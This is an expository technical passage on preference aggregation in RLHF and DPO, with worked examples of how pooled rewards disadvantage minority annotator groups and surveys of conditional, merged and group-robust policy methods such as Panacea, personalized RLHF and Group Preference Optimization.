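# Conditional, merged and group-robust policies as alternatives to a single aggregated reward

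## What a single aggregated reward does to disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to adapt a pre-trained language model to what people want. Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to those choices, then train the model to produce responses that score highly. They usually fit a single reward to everyone's choices, without identifying who made each one, so this aggregated reward has to represent people who may want opposite things.

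Several methods are meant to keep some of this disagreement by changing the model itself. Developers can train it to take into account who is asking, blend the weights of several separately trained models, or train one model to do well for the group it serves worst. All of these methods reuse the standard method's formulas.

### From comparisons to a policy

A record of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such records into a score, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it, the model amounts to

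$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt $x$ picks $y_1$ over $y_2$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $P$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the margin, $m$. A margin of 0 means annotators are equally likely to pick either response, and a margin of 2.2 means they pick the first nine times in ten. Fitting the reward means choosing $r$ to minimise the log loss, the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

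The next step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

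This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds because the objective for a given prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

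Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward. It comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Since that model uses only differences, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

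$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A developer can minimise this directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is again a margin, now the one the policy implies. Both routes have the same weakness in handling disagreement, because each fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's judgements at once.

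### Implicit averaging

Suppose annotators from two preference groups compare responses a and b to the same prompt. A preference group is a set of people whose judgements come from a single distribution. Group A makes up 70% of the annotators and prefers a to b with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 30% and prefers a with probability 0.2. A random judgement from the pool favours a with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$.

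If a share $p$ of the judgements favours a, the log loss on this pair at margin $m$ is $-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(m))$. Its slope in $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. With $p = 0.69$, the fitted margin is $\log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form for several groups. The pooled preference is $\sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$, where $\eta(u)$ is the share of group $u$ and $p_u$ is its own preference probability, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that sum. The paper describes this as implicit averaging and builds on it to prove an impossibility theorem about serving distinctive minorities with one reward.

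| | Group A | Group B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Probability of preferring a | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Margin fitted to these judgements alone | 2.20 | −1.39 | 0.80 |
| Log loss under the pooled margin of 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Log loss if each group has its own margin | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Pooling raises log loss by about 0.13 for group A and 0.51 for group B. Group B's loss becomes 1.01, so it would be better off with a reward that scored a and b equally, which has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69 (the match with the pooled probability is a coincidence).

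Optimisation then amplifies the average preference. Under the closed-form solution, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of a over b by $\exp(0.80/\beta)$. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b a probability of 0.5 each. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces a 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, this rises to about 99.97%, and members of group B almost never see the answer that most of them want.

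Many developers discard more of the minority's judgements before this stage, by collecting several labels per pair and keeping only the majority's choice. In the example, the majority of five randomly drawn annotators picks a 82% of the time, which raises the fitted margin from 0.80 to 1.54. Keeping every label does not fully solve this in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both on majority labels and on all individual labels and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. Whichever labels they were trained on, the models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that had split the annotators and pairs with high agreement. Under the formula, a divisive pair should get a margin near zero. The models probably miss this because they have to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will divide people, and the text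 gives little indication. The 0.69 in the example is therefore something of a best case.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect on a minority by using GPT-4 to simulate the judgements of two user groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy was 0.728 for the majority and 0.488 for the minority. At ten to one, it was 0.716 for the majority and 0.42 for the minority, which is worse than chance. Most of the drop in minority accuracy had occurred by two to one, a milder imbalance than the 70/30 split above. However, simulated annotators follow their instructions more consistently than people do, and real groups are unlikely to separate so cleanly.

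### An average of probabilities, not of rewards

Pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities rather than their reward margins, so the result is not a fair average of their preferences, even when one model must serve both. In the example, the share-weighted average of the two groups' margins is $0.7 \times 2.20 - 0.3 \times 1.39 = 1.12$, whereas the pooled fit gives 0.80. The pooled margin is smaller because the logistic function flattens out at both ends, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

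The average margin and the pooled probability can favour different options. Suppose the 70% of people in group A prefer a mildly, with a margin of 1, and the 30% in group B prefer b strongly, with a margin of −4. The average margin is −0.5, which favours b, but the pooled probability of preferring a is 0.517, so the aggregated reward ranks a higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who depend on the grant.

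With more than two responses, no single set of scores can, in general, reproduce the pooled probabilities. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Pooling gives a margin of 0.80 between the first and second responses and between the second and third. A single set of scores would then need a margin of 1.60 between the first and third, but the pooled judgements give 1.05. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons are sampled evenly across all pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

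The Borda count of a response depends on which other responses are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) constructs a case with two equally large user types in which raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the other two. The reversal persists with infinitely many comparisons, so more data does not help. In another case from the paper, one type strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. The average reward is highest for short and long summaries, but the Borda count ranks medium first. Medium beats either rival only about 50.3% of the time, but a low $\beta$ magnifies small leads.

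A developer cannot recover the average reward from anonymous single comparisons, even with a better fitting method. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one comparison per user reveals the average win probability but leaves the average utility undetermined. Strength of preference shows only when the same person judges the same pair repeatedly. They cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site for comparing models, in which 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

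A single reward model averages over conflicting instructions to annotators just as it averages over conflicting annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt, one written to trick a chatbot, above a safe response. The model trained only on harmlessness judgements did so 3.7% of the time, and the model trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time. Pooling did improve accuracy in judging helpfulness, from 49.5% for the harmlessness model, which is about chance, to 68.2% for the combined one.

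### Where disagreement comes from

A pooled figure of 0.69 does not show why people disagreed. It could come from groups A and B, or from a single group in which 69% of people prefer a and 31% prefer b because of personal taste. It could also come from a population that prefers a nine times in ten but labels carelessly, so that 52.5% of its labels are effectively coin flips. All three produce the same data and the same margin of 0.80, but they call for different remedies.

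Of these, carelessness does the least harm to the standard method. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward still ranks responses by their average reward if the noise is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. In the careless population, the noise shrinks the margin from 2.20 to 0.80, but a stays ahead, as it should. Better instructions and quality checks address the problem. Conflict between groups is structured, unlike this noise, and can reverse the order.

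Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human labels per pair, and found that annotators diverged on about 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. They built a taxonomy of causes from samples of the divergent pairs, some of which had more than one cause. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, accounted for 14% and 24%. The samples were small, and the three researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately with one another, but the case against treating disagreement as mere noise looks strong.

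Disagreement between annotators need not follow demographic lines. A preference for short answers, for example, may be unrelated to age or race. *AltRA-Test* (2026) divides the annotators of DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the whole pool, whereas it would be well above 0.20 if the groups were internally united. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of how people label election-related posts, the strongest link between a demographic trait and a labelling habit was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, between political ideology and the label "speculation". Both studies concern content labels rather than preferences between responses, so they are only indirect evidence.

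Group differences can matter even when they are small on average. *AltRA-Test* checks whether language models can stand in for human annotators. Four models passed when the annotator panels came from the whole pool, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups. The other three all narrowly failed for the Latinx group.

Group-level methods act directly only on conflict between groups. In the two-group example, giving each group its own margin lowers the average log loss from 0.62 to 0.38. The remaining 0.38 comes from disagreement within the groups, whether from taste or carelessness, and knowing a person's group cannot remove it. Redrawing the groups can turn some of this disagreement into disagreement between groups. For example, a latent group, inferred from the judgements instead of recorded labels, may include people from every demographic category who prefer short answers. Inferring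 such groups requires several judgements per person, though, because a single dissenting judgement could equally be a mistake.

### Trade-offs between groups, and policies that avoid them

If the policy must treat everyone alike, the only number to choose in this example is the margin $m$. Raising $m$ anywhere between −1.39 and 2.20 helps group A and hurts group B, so the values in this range form a Pareto front. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines the Pareto front for rewards as the set of models for which no other model improves one reward without sacrificing another.

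The standard way to reach a chosen point on the front is scalarisation, training on a weighted sum of rewards $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$, where the preference weights $\mu_i$ sum to one and set how much each reward $R_i$ matters. Pooling is also a scalarisation, but of the groups' losses, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that depend on who happened to do the annotating. Equal weights would give a margin of 0.20, with losses of 0.62 for A and 0.76 for B, compared with 0.45 and 1.01 under pooling.

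Scalarisation requires a separate training run for every set of weights. Rame and colleagues note that small changes in preference can change the solution considerably, so the weights have to be closely spaced. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 runs and four rewards need 286.

The alternatives handle this disagreement differently. A conditional policy receives a group label, a representation of the user or a stated preference as an extra input, and learns from the data how its answers should vary with that input. A merged policy, or soup, is a weighted average of the weights of expert policies, each fine-tuned on one reward. A new trade-off therefore needs only new mixing weights $\lambda$, although this relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. Group-robust training keeps one model and minimises the worst-group loss, which is the largest of the groups' average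 losses. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this with the DPO loss. Chakraborty and colleagues pursue the same aim with a max-min policy, trained using a separate reward for each group.

These methods can also differ in whether the policy takes the user's group as an input. A group-blind policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, gives the same response distribution to everyone who sends the same prompt, while a conditional policy, $\pi(y \mid x, g)$, also depends on the group $g$. Robust training can produce either kind. Ramesh and colleagues add the group label to the prompt, whereas the max-min policy does not use one. Shirali and colleagues see a case for a single policy for everybody when user types cannot be observed once the model is in use, and when a shared standard of truth or safety should outweigh individual preference.

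If the group label is available and acceptable to use, conditioning on it can reduce loss substantially. A conditional policy can have a margin of 2.20 for group A and −1.39 for group B, with losses of 0.33 and 0.50 respectively. A group-blind policy with the same loss of 0.33 for A has a loss of 1.86 for B.

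## Training one policy conditioned on the user or the group

A group-blind policy must use one margin for everyone who sends the same prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, trace this to an unstated assumption in standard RLHF that the probability of preferring one response to another does not depend on who is judging. They think the assumption may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where people largely want the same thing, but not for style. When the assumption fails, the smaller group bears more of the error, as group B does in the two-group example. A conditional policy, $\pi(y \mid x, g)$, does not make this assumption.

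### The optimum for each group

Suppose each group has its own reward $r_g$ and makes up a share $\eta(g)$ of users. The training objective is the standard one, averaged over groups:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g \eta(g)\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,g)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x,g)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy can have a different response distribution for each value of $g$, so its behaviour towards one group places no limit on its behaviour towards another. The sum is therefore largest when each group's term is largest, and each term is the familiar objective with $r_g$ in place of $r$. The solution keeps its earlier form:

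$$\pi^*(y \mid x, g) = \frac{1}{Z(x,g)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r_g(x,y)\Big)$$

The shares $\eta(g)$ no longer appear. Under pooling, the 70/30 split helped set the margin for everyone, whereas here a group gets the same answers whether it makes up 30% of users or 3%. This is exactly true only for a policy with unlimited flexibility. Real models share most of their parameters across groups, and a large group still supplies most of the training signal.

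DPO can be conditioned on $g$ in the same way. A developer replaces $\pi(y \mid x)$ with $\pi(y \mid x, g)$ in the loss, and $Z(x,g)$ cancels because both responses in a comparison share a prompt and an annotator. The only new requirement is a record of $g$ for every comparison.

In the two-group example, this gives margins of 2.20 for group A and −1.39 for group B. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces a for group A 90% of the time and for group B 20% of the time, which matches how often each group prefers it. With $\beta = 0.1$, group A almost always gets a, and group B gets it about once in a million times. With a low $\beta$, the policy now overrides the minority within each group rather than group B as a whole.

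### What the condition can be

The condition can take several forms, with different demands on the training data and on the user.

| Condition | What developers train | What the policy needs at use | New groups or weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group description in the prompt | One policy, on comparisons marked with the annotator's group | The user's group, in words | Possible if the new description resembles familiar ones |
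| Stated preference in the prompt | One policy, on instructions paired with matching rewards or judgements | A sentence about what the user wants | Possible for new wordings and combinations, less certain for new kinds of wish |
| Vector of preference weights | One policy, on many different weightings | One number per reward | New weightings of the same rewards; a new reward needs more training |
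| Learned user embedding | One policy and a small block of numbers per user | A user identifier | New users get a generic embedding until they have given feedback |
| Separate adapter per group | One set of additional weights per group | A label that selects the adapter | None; a new group needs its own data and adapter |

A group description is the easiest of these to try, because a pre-trained model already associates groups with opinions, but it has little effect without further training. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, found that on questions where demographic groups disagree, models given a one-line persona chose their assigned group's most common answer only about 2 percentage points more often than another group's. The difference was 13 points for models with a DPO-trained adapter for each group. The persona models were not trained on the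 groups' answers, so the 2-point difference doesn't measure how well a policy trained with group labels would do.

Prompts can also contain a preference directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Personalized Soups (2023) uses hand-written prompts for either-or preferences on several rewards, and its Prompted-MORL variant trains one policy on all of them. Rewards-in-Context (2024) adds reward information to the prompts during supervised fine-tuning. Prompting lets users state a wish in ordinary language, but the training data determine how strongly the policy responds to a phrase such as "fairly brief", and the response may not match what the user meant.

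Training a separate adapter for each group is the limiting case of conditioning, since the groups share only a frozen base model. The label selects the adapter weights, so the label cannot go unused, and one group's data cannot interfere with another's. But a small group's adapter doesn't benefit from other groups' data, even where their judgements agree.

### Reward weights as the input

When the policy is conditioned on preference weights $\mu$, the group reward $r_g$ in the solution becomes the weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$. Suppose a user asks how cars get stolen, and an informative answer scores 2 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight $\mu$ and harmlessness has $1-\mu$, the margin in favour of answering is $2\mu - 3(1-\mu) = 5\mu - 3$, which changes sign at $\mu = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities,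 the best policy answers 0.7% of the time at $\mu = 0.5$ and 99.3% of the time at $\mu = 0.7$. On a single prompt, a smooth change in the weights can therefore cause an almost abrupt change from refusals to answers. The trade-off is gradual only on average across prompts, because different prompts switch at different weights.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, feed the weights into the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Their problem is one of leverage, because a handful of numbers has to steer a model with billions of parameters. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. Even a modest correction has nearly 20 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, which makes it hard to generate a new one for every weighting. Panacea learns a single correction and lets the user's weights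 set the strength of some of its components:

$$W(\mu) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mu_i\, u_{k+i} v_{k+i}^\top$$

Here each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a rank-one correction formed from two vectors. The first sum has $k$ components that every weighting shares, with learned strengths $\sigma_i$. All the main experiments use $k = 8$. The second sum has one component for each of the $m$ rewards, multiplied by the user's weight for that reward. The scale $s$ is learned separately for each weight matrix.

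For each training batch, the procedure draws a random weighting, inserts it into every layer and computes the model's performance on each reward. It then combines these results using the same weighting and updates the vectors, the shared strengths and the scales. The combination can be a weighted sum or a Tchebycheff function, which depends only on the reward with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. After training, the model can use a new weighting without further optimisation.

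Because the preference weights sum to one, $W(\mu)$ equals $\sum_i \mu_i W(e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the weighting that puts everything on reward $i$. Panacea's model for a mixed preference is therefore the weighted average of its own single-reward models, as in rewarded soups. But Panacea optimises the mixtures as well as the single-reward models during training, whereas rewarded soups train only the single-reward models and rely on their averages performing well.

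Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the full Pareto front for almost every weighting under two assumptions, which they consider easy to satisfy. The first is that the adapted model can reach the optimum for every weighting, and the second is that the policies can represent any distribution over responses. The first seems demanding, because only one simple component per reward in each matrix varies with the preference. The theorem mostly establishes that the training objective is the right one, since maximising average performance will make the model optimal for all weightings if it has the capacity to be.

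The experiments compare Panacea with rewarded soups. Their main measure is hypervolume, the volume of the score space that a set of policies covers. A larger value means a better front. The scale depends on the scores used, so only values in the same row of the table are comparable.

| Rewards | Base model and training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 7B, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
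| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 7B, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three chat traits | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten chat traits | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

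With RLHF, Panacea's hypervolume is 26% to 77% larger, but with DPO the gain is 1% to 6%. With the Tchebycheff function, the Llama 1 DPO result drops to 0.317, slightly below rewarded soups. The RLHF results come from scoring generated responses with reward models, whereas the DPO results measure how often the policy's implied margins rank existing pairs correctly. That accuracy may not change much even when the responses do. The large advantage on ten traits, such as humorous, formal and concise, comes from supervised fine-tuning on text that Llama 3 itself was prompted to write with those traits. It is stronger evidence about scaling to many weights than about conflicts between real people.

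On Llama 1, Panacea's front was also better than the front from 11 models, each trained separately for one weighting. Researchers usually treat such separately trained models as an upper bound. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the model learns for one reward helps with the other. No model can score higher on a weighted sum than a model that is optimal for that weighting, so the 11 baselines must have fallen short of their optima.

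*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* describes two related designs. Conditional Language Policy (CLP; Wang et al., 2024) injects the reward weights into the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. HoE (Li et al., 2025) uses routers to select and combine small expert adapters for a given preference. More recent papers that pursue a single model for all weightings include *One Model for All* (2026) and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026).

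These methods depend on which weightings are used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the standard objective as maximising the expected return over preferences. A policy can have a high average return and still perform poorly on rare weightings, such as those that put almost all the weight on one of ten rewards. The paper instead proposes an adversarial distribution of preferences, which would focus training on weightings where the policy performs badly.

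Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) object in *Evolutionary Soups* that a preference-conditioned method produces one model per weighting, with no guarantee that it is the best available for that weighting. They prefer to evaluate a set of candidates in advance and pick the one that scores highest under the user's weights. On a summarisation task, they found that merging experts with mixing weights equal to the user's preference weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility. Because this result is for merged experts, it is only indirect evidence about Panacea. Choosing among pre-evaluated candidates would work for Panacea too. If the input (0.6, 0.4) gives better results for a user whose real weights are (0.5, 0.5), a developer can use (0.6, 0.4) for that user.

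### Users and groups as the input

A vector of weights requires a list of rewards, and Li and colleagues object that developers can rarely list every dimension on which users differ. Their method, personalized RLHF, instead learns the differences from users' own comparisons. Each training record includes an identifier for the annotator and, where available, text about that person, such as demographic details or a description of their preferences. A small user model turns this information into an embedding, a block of numbers that the language model processes together with the prompt.

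The text part of the embedding consists of the language model's ordinary embeddings of the words. For the identifier, one version of the user model uses

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ is common to all users and $o_i$ is an offset for user $i$. Training fits the embeddings and the language model together, using a personalized form of DPO. Since $e_0$ is part of everyone's embedding, every comparison in the dataset helps to train it, and the offset has to capture only what is distinctive about one person. A new user without an identifier gets $e_0$ alone, plus any text they have provided. With neither an identifier nor text, the model gives a non-personalized response.

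An embedding takes far less storage than an adapter. One with ten token positions and 4,096 numbers per position, for example, has about 41,000 numbers per user, roughly one five-hundredth of the 20 million in the adapter above. Li and colleagues tested the approach on two synthetic tasks and on a real conversation dataset with 1,500 users. They report that its responses matched individual preferences more closely than those of standard RLHF or of personalization through prompts. The approach's main limitation is that new users have no offset until they have supplied comparisons and the developer has trained on them.

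Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, address this by learning how to infer a group's preferences from a few examples. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adds a separate module to the language model. The module is a transformer, the same type of neural network as the language model, but it predicts preference scores instead of text. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of a prompt with one possible response, and $q_i$ the group's score for that response. In each training step, the procedure picks a group $g$ at random and splits its $n$ examples into $m$ context examples, whose scores the module can see, and $n-m$ targets, whose scores it has to predict. It maximises

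$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(q_i \mid z_{1:n},\, q_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the module's parameters. The module has no information about the order of the examples, because a set of opinions has no natural order, and it predicts each target from the context without looking at the other targets. At use, it receives a few scored examples from a new group and predicts the rest without any change to its parameters.

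GPO only estimates the group's reward, the $r_g$ in the conditional optimum. A developer still has to fine-tune the policy on that estimate or use it to choose among candidate responses. The experiments test only the estimate, on multiple-choice survey questions. OpinionQA has 500 questions with answers from 22 US demographic groups, and GlobalOpinionQA has 2,554 questions with answers from 14 countries. For OpinionQA, Zhao and colleagues trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the others.

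With 15 or 20 context examples, depending on the base model, GPO's predicted answer distributions scored on average 7.1% higher than the next-best method's on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. On the US data, the next-best method was a language model fine-tuned to use such examples in its prompt. On the country data, that method needed about 4.7 times as much training time as GPO. Putting the examples in the prompt of a model without this training made its predictions of US opinion worse than the unprompted model's. Training a separate reward model per group also did poorly, possibly because it overfitted to so few examples. Unlike separate models, which are at a disadvantage when data are scarce, GPO can draw on what it has learned from other groups, and it improved as the number of training groups grew.

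Answering survey questions is very different from holding a conversation, however. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long responses, that all their data were in English and that fitting a group's opinions could make a model less helpful or less harmless.

### What a person wants and who the person is

Some of these inputs describe what a person wants, such as reward weights, a stated preference or an embedding learned from that person's choices. Others, such as a demographic description or a group adapter, describe who the person is, so the policy has to predict what they want. The second kind requires only a label from the user, but it works well only to the extent that members of a group have similar preferences.

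Suppose group B, whose members prefer a with an average probability of 0.2, consists of two kinds of people. Seven-eighths of them prefer a with probability 0.1, and the other eighth prefer it with probability 0.9, exactly like group A. This gives the right average, since $0.875 \times 0.1 + 0.125 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. The log losses are as follows:

| Margin used for group B | Typical members (7/8) | Atypical members (1/8) | Group B average |
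|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Group's own, −1.39 | 0.36 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Each person's own, −2.20 or 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Conditioning on the group halves the group's average loss but more than triples the loss of its atypical members. These members did better under the pooled reward because most of the whole population agreed with them. Group-level evaluation would not reveal this increase, since it measures only the average, which falls from 1.01 to 0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would wrongly give them b in all but about one case in a million.

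The numbers are invented, but this kind of variation is common. In the chatbot-safety ratings that *AltRA-Test* analysed, annotators from the same demographic group agreed about as much as annotators from the whole pool. Zhao, Dang and Grover also tested GPO on individuals, because opinions differ within demographic groups. They took 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers from each respondent, used 12 of the answers as context and predicted the other 18. GPO was more accurate across the 15 topics than the other methods, which included prompting a language model with a profile of the person's income, religion, age and other traits.

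This supports conditioning on what people have chosen, but GPO was trained on other respondents' answers and the prompted model was not, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the person's own answers. The comparison also averages over everyone, so it does not show the effect on people whose opinions are unusual for their group, who are the most likely to benefit.

Asking people directly is difficult because many preferences are hard to put into words, which is why Li and colleagues learn them from feedback. A stated preference can also conflict with a group label, as when someone from a group that tends to like long answers asks for a short one. If every training example pairs a group with its typical preference, the policy can't learn which input should take priority. Developers can address this by including examples of atypical members in which the preferred response follows the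 stated preference rather than the label.

### Policies that ignore the condition

A policy given the group label may not learn to use it. In the two-group example, knowing the group reduces the average log loss by 0.24. This is the mutual information between the group and the choice, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is zero when all groups have the same preference probabilities. If only one comparison in 20 resembles the example and the groups agree on the rest, using the label reduces the overall loss by 0.012. Training can capture a gain that small with enough data, but a short fine-tuning run or inaccurate labels may leave the policy close to group-blind.

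A policy is less likely to ignore the condition if the training data contains more pairs whose preferred response depends on it. Suppose the dataset contains the same pair twice, with a person from group A choosing a and a person from group B choosing b. A policy that ignores the group label can do no better than a margin of zero on these two records, at a loss of 0.69 each, while a policy that uses it can bring the loss close to zero. Methods based on reward weights can create such contrasts by scoring the same responses under different weights. Panacea does something similar when it draws a new weighting for each batch. A developer who conditions on real users cannot recompute their judgements and needs different people to judge the same pairs. GPO has such contrasts because the survey data contains every group's answers to the same questions, so the module can tell groups apart only by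 the context examples.

A developer can also filter the training data. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues dropped questions on which all the groups in a comparison shared the same most common answer, and questions with too few respondents. This left 939 of 1,065 training questions for political leaning but only 450 for gender. Filtering makes group differences easier to learn, but a policy trained only on questions that divide the groups may learn to exaggerate their differences on questions where they agree, so the developer should probably keep some of those questions too.

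How the condition enters the model also matters. In Panacea, the learned strengths of the shared components ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.01, while preference weights lie between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the preference could dominate everything else, and if the scale were too small, it would have almost no effect. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 0.00001 to 1, all of which produced much worse fronts than a scale learned separately for each matrix.

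Average loss is a poor check for this failure, since a policy that ignores the label may lose only 0.012. Swapping the labels on the same prompts is a more direct test. The margin should change sign on pairs where the groups disagree, as in the two-group example, and hardly move on pairs where they agree.

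## What aligning a model to a demographic group changes

Swapping the labels can show that a policy uses its condition, but it can't show what else the training has changed. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues measured both in August 2026. They aligned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 US demographic groups using three methods, producing 156 conditioned models. The groups divide people by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status.

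The training data came from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message a user might send to a chatbot, and wrote replies arguing for each answer option. For each group, the preferred reply was one for the answer its members gave most often, and the rejected reply was one for another option. The first method only adds a one-line description of the user to the prompt. The other two train an adapter for each group, one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies alone and the other by DPO on the pairs.

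### Unequal gains

Zhao and colleagues tested models on up to 265 held-out questions per group and measured how often a model favoured its group's most common answer. Averaged over all models and groups, the rate was 39.8% before any conditioning, 40.9% with the prompt, 44.7% after SFT and 47.1% after DPO.

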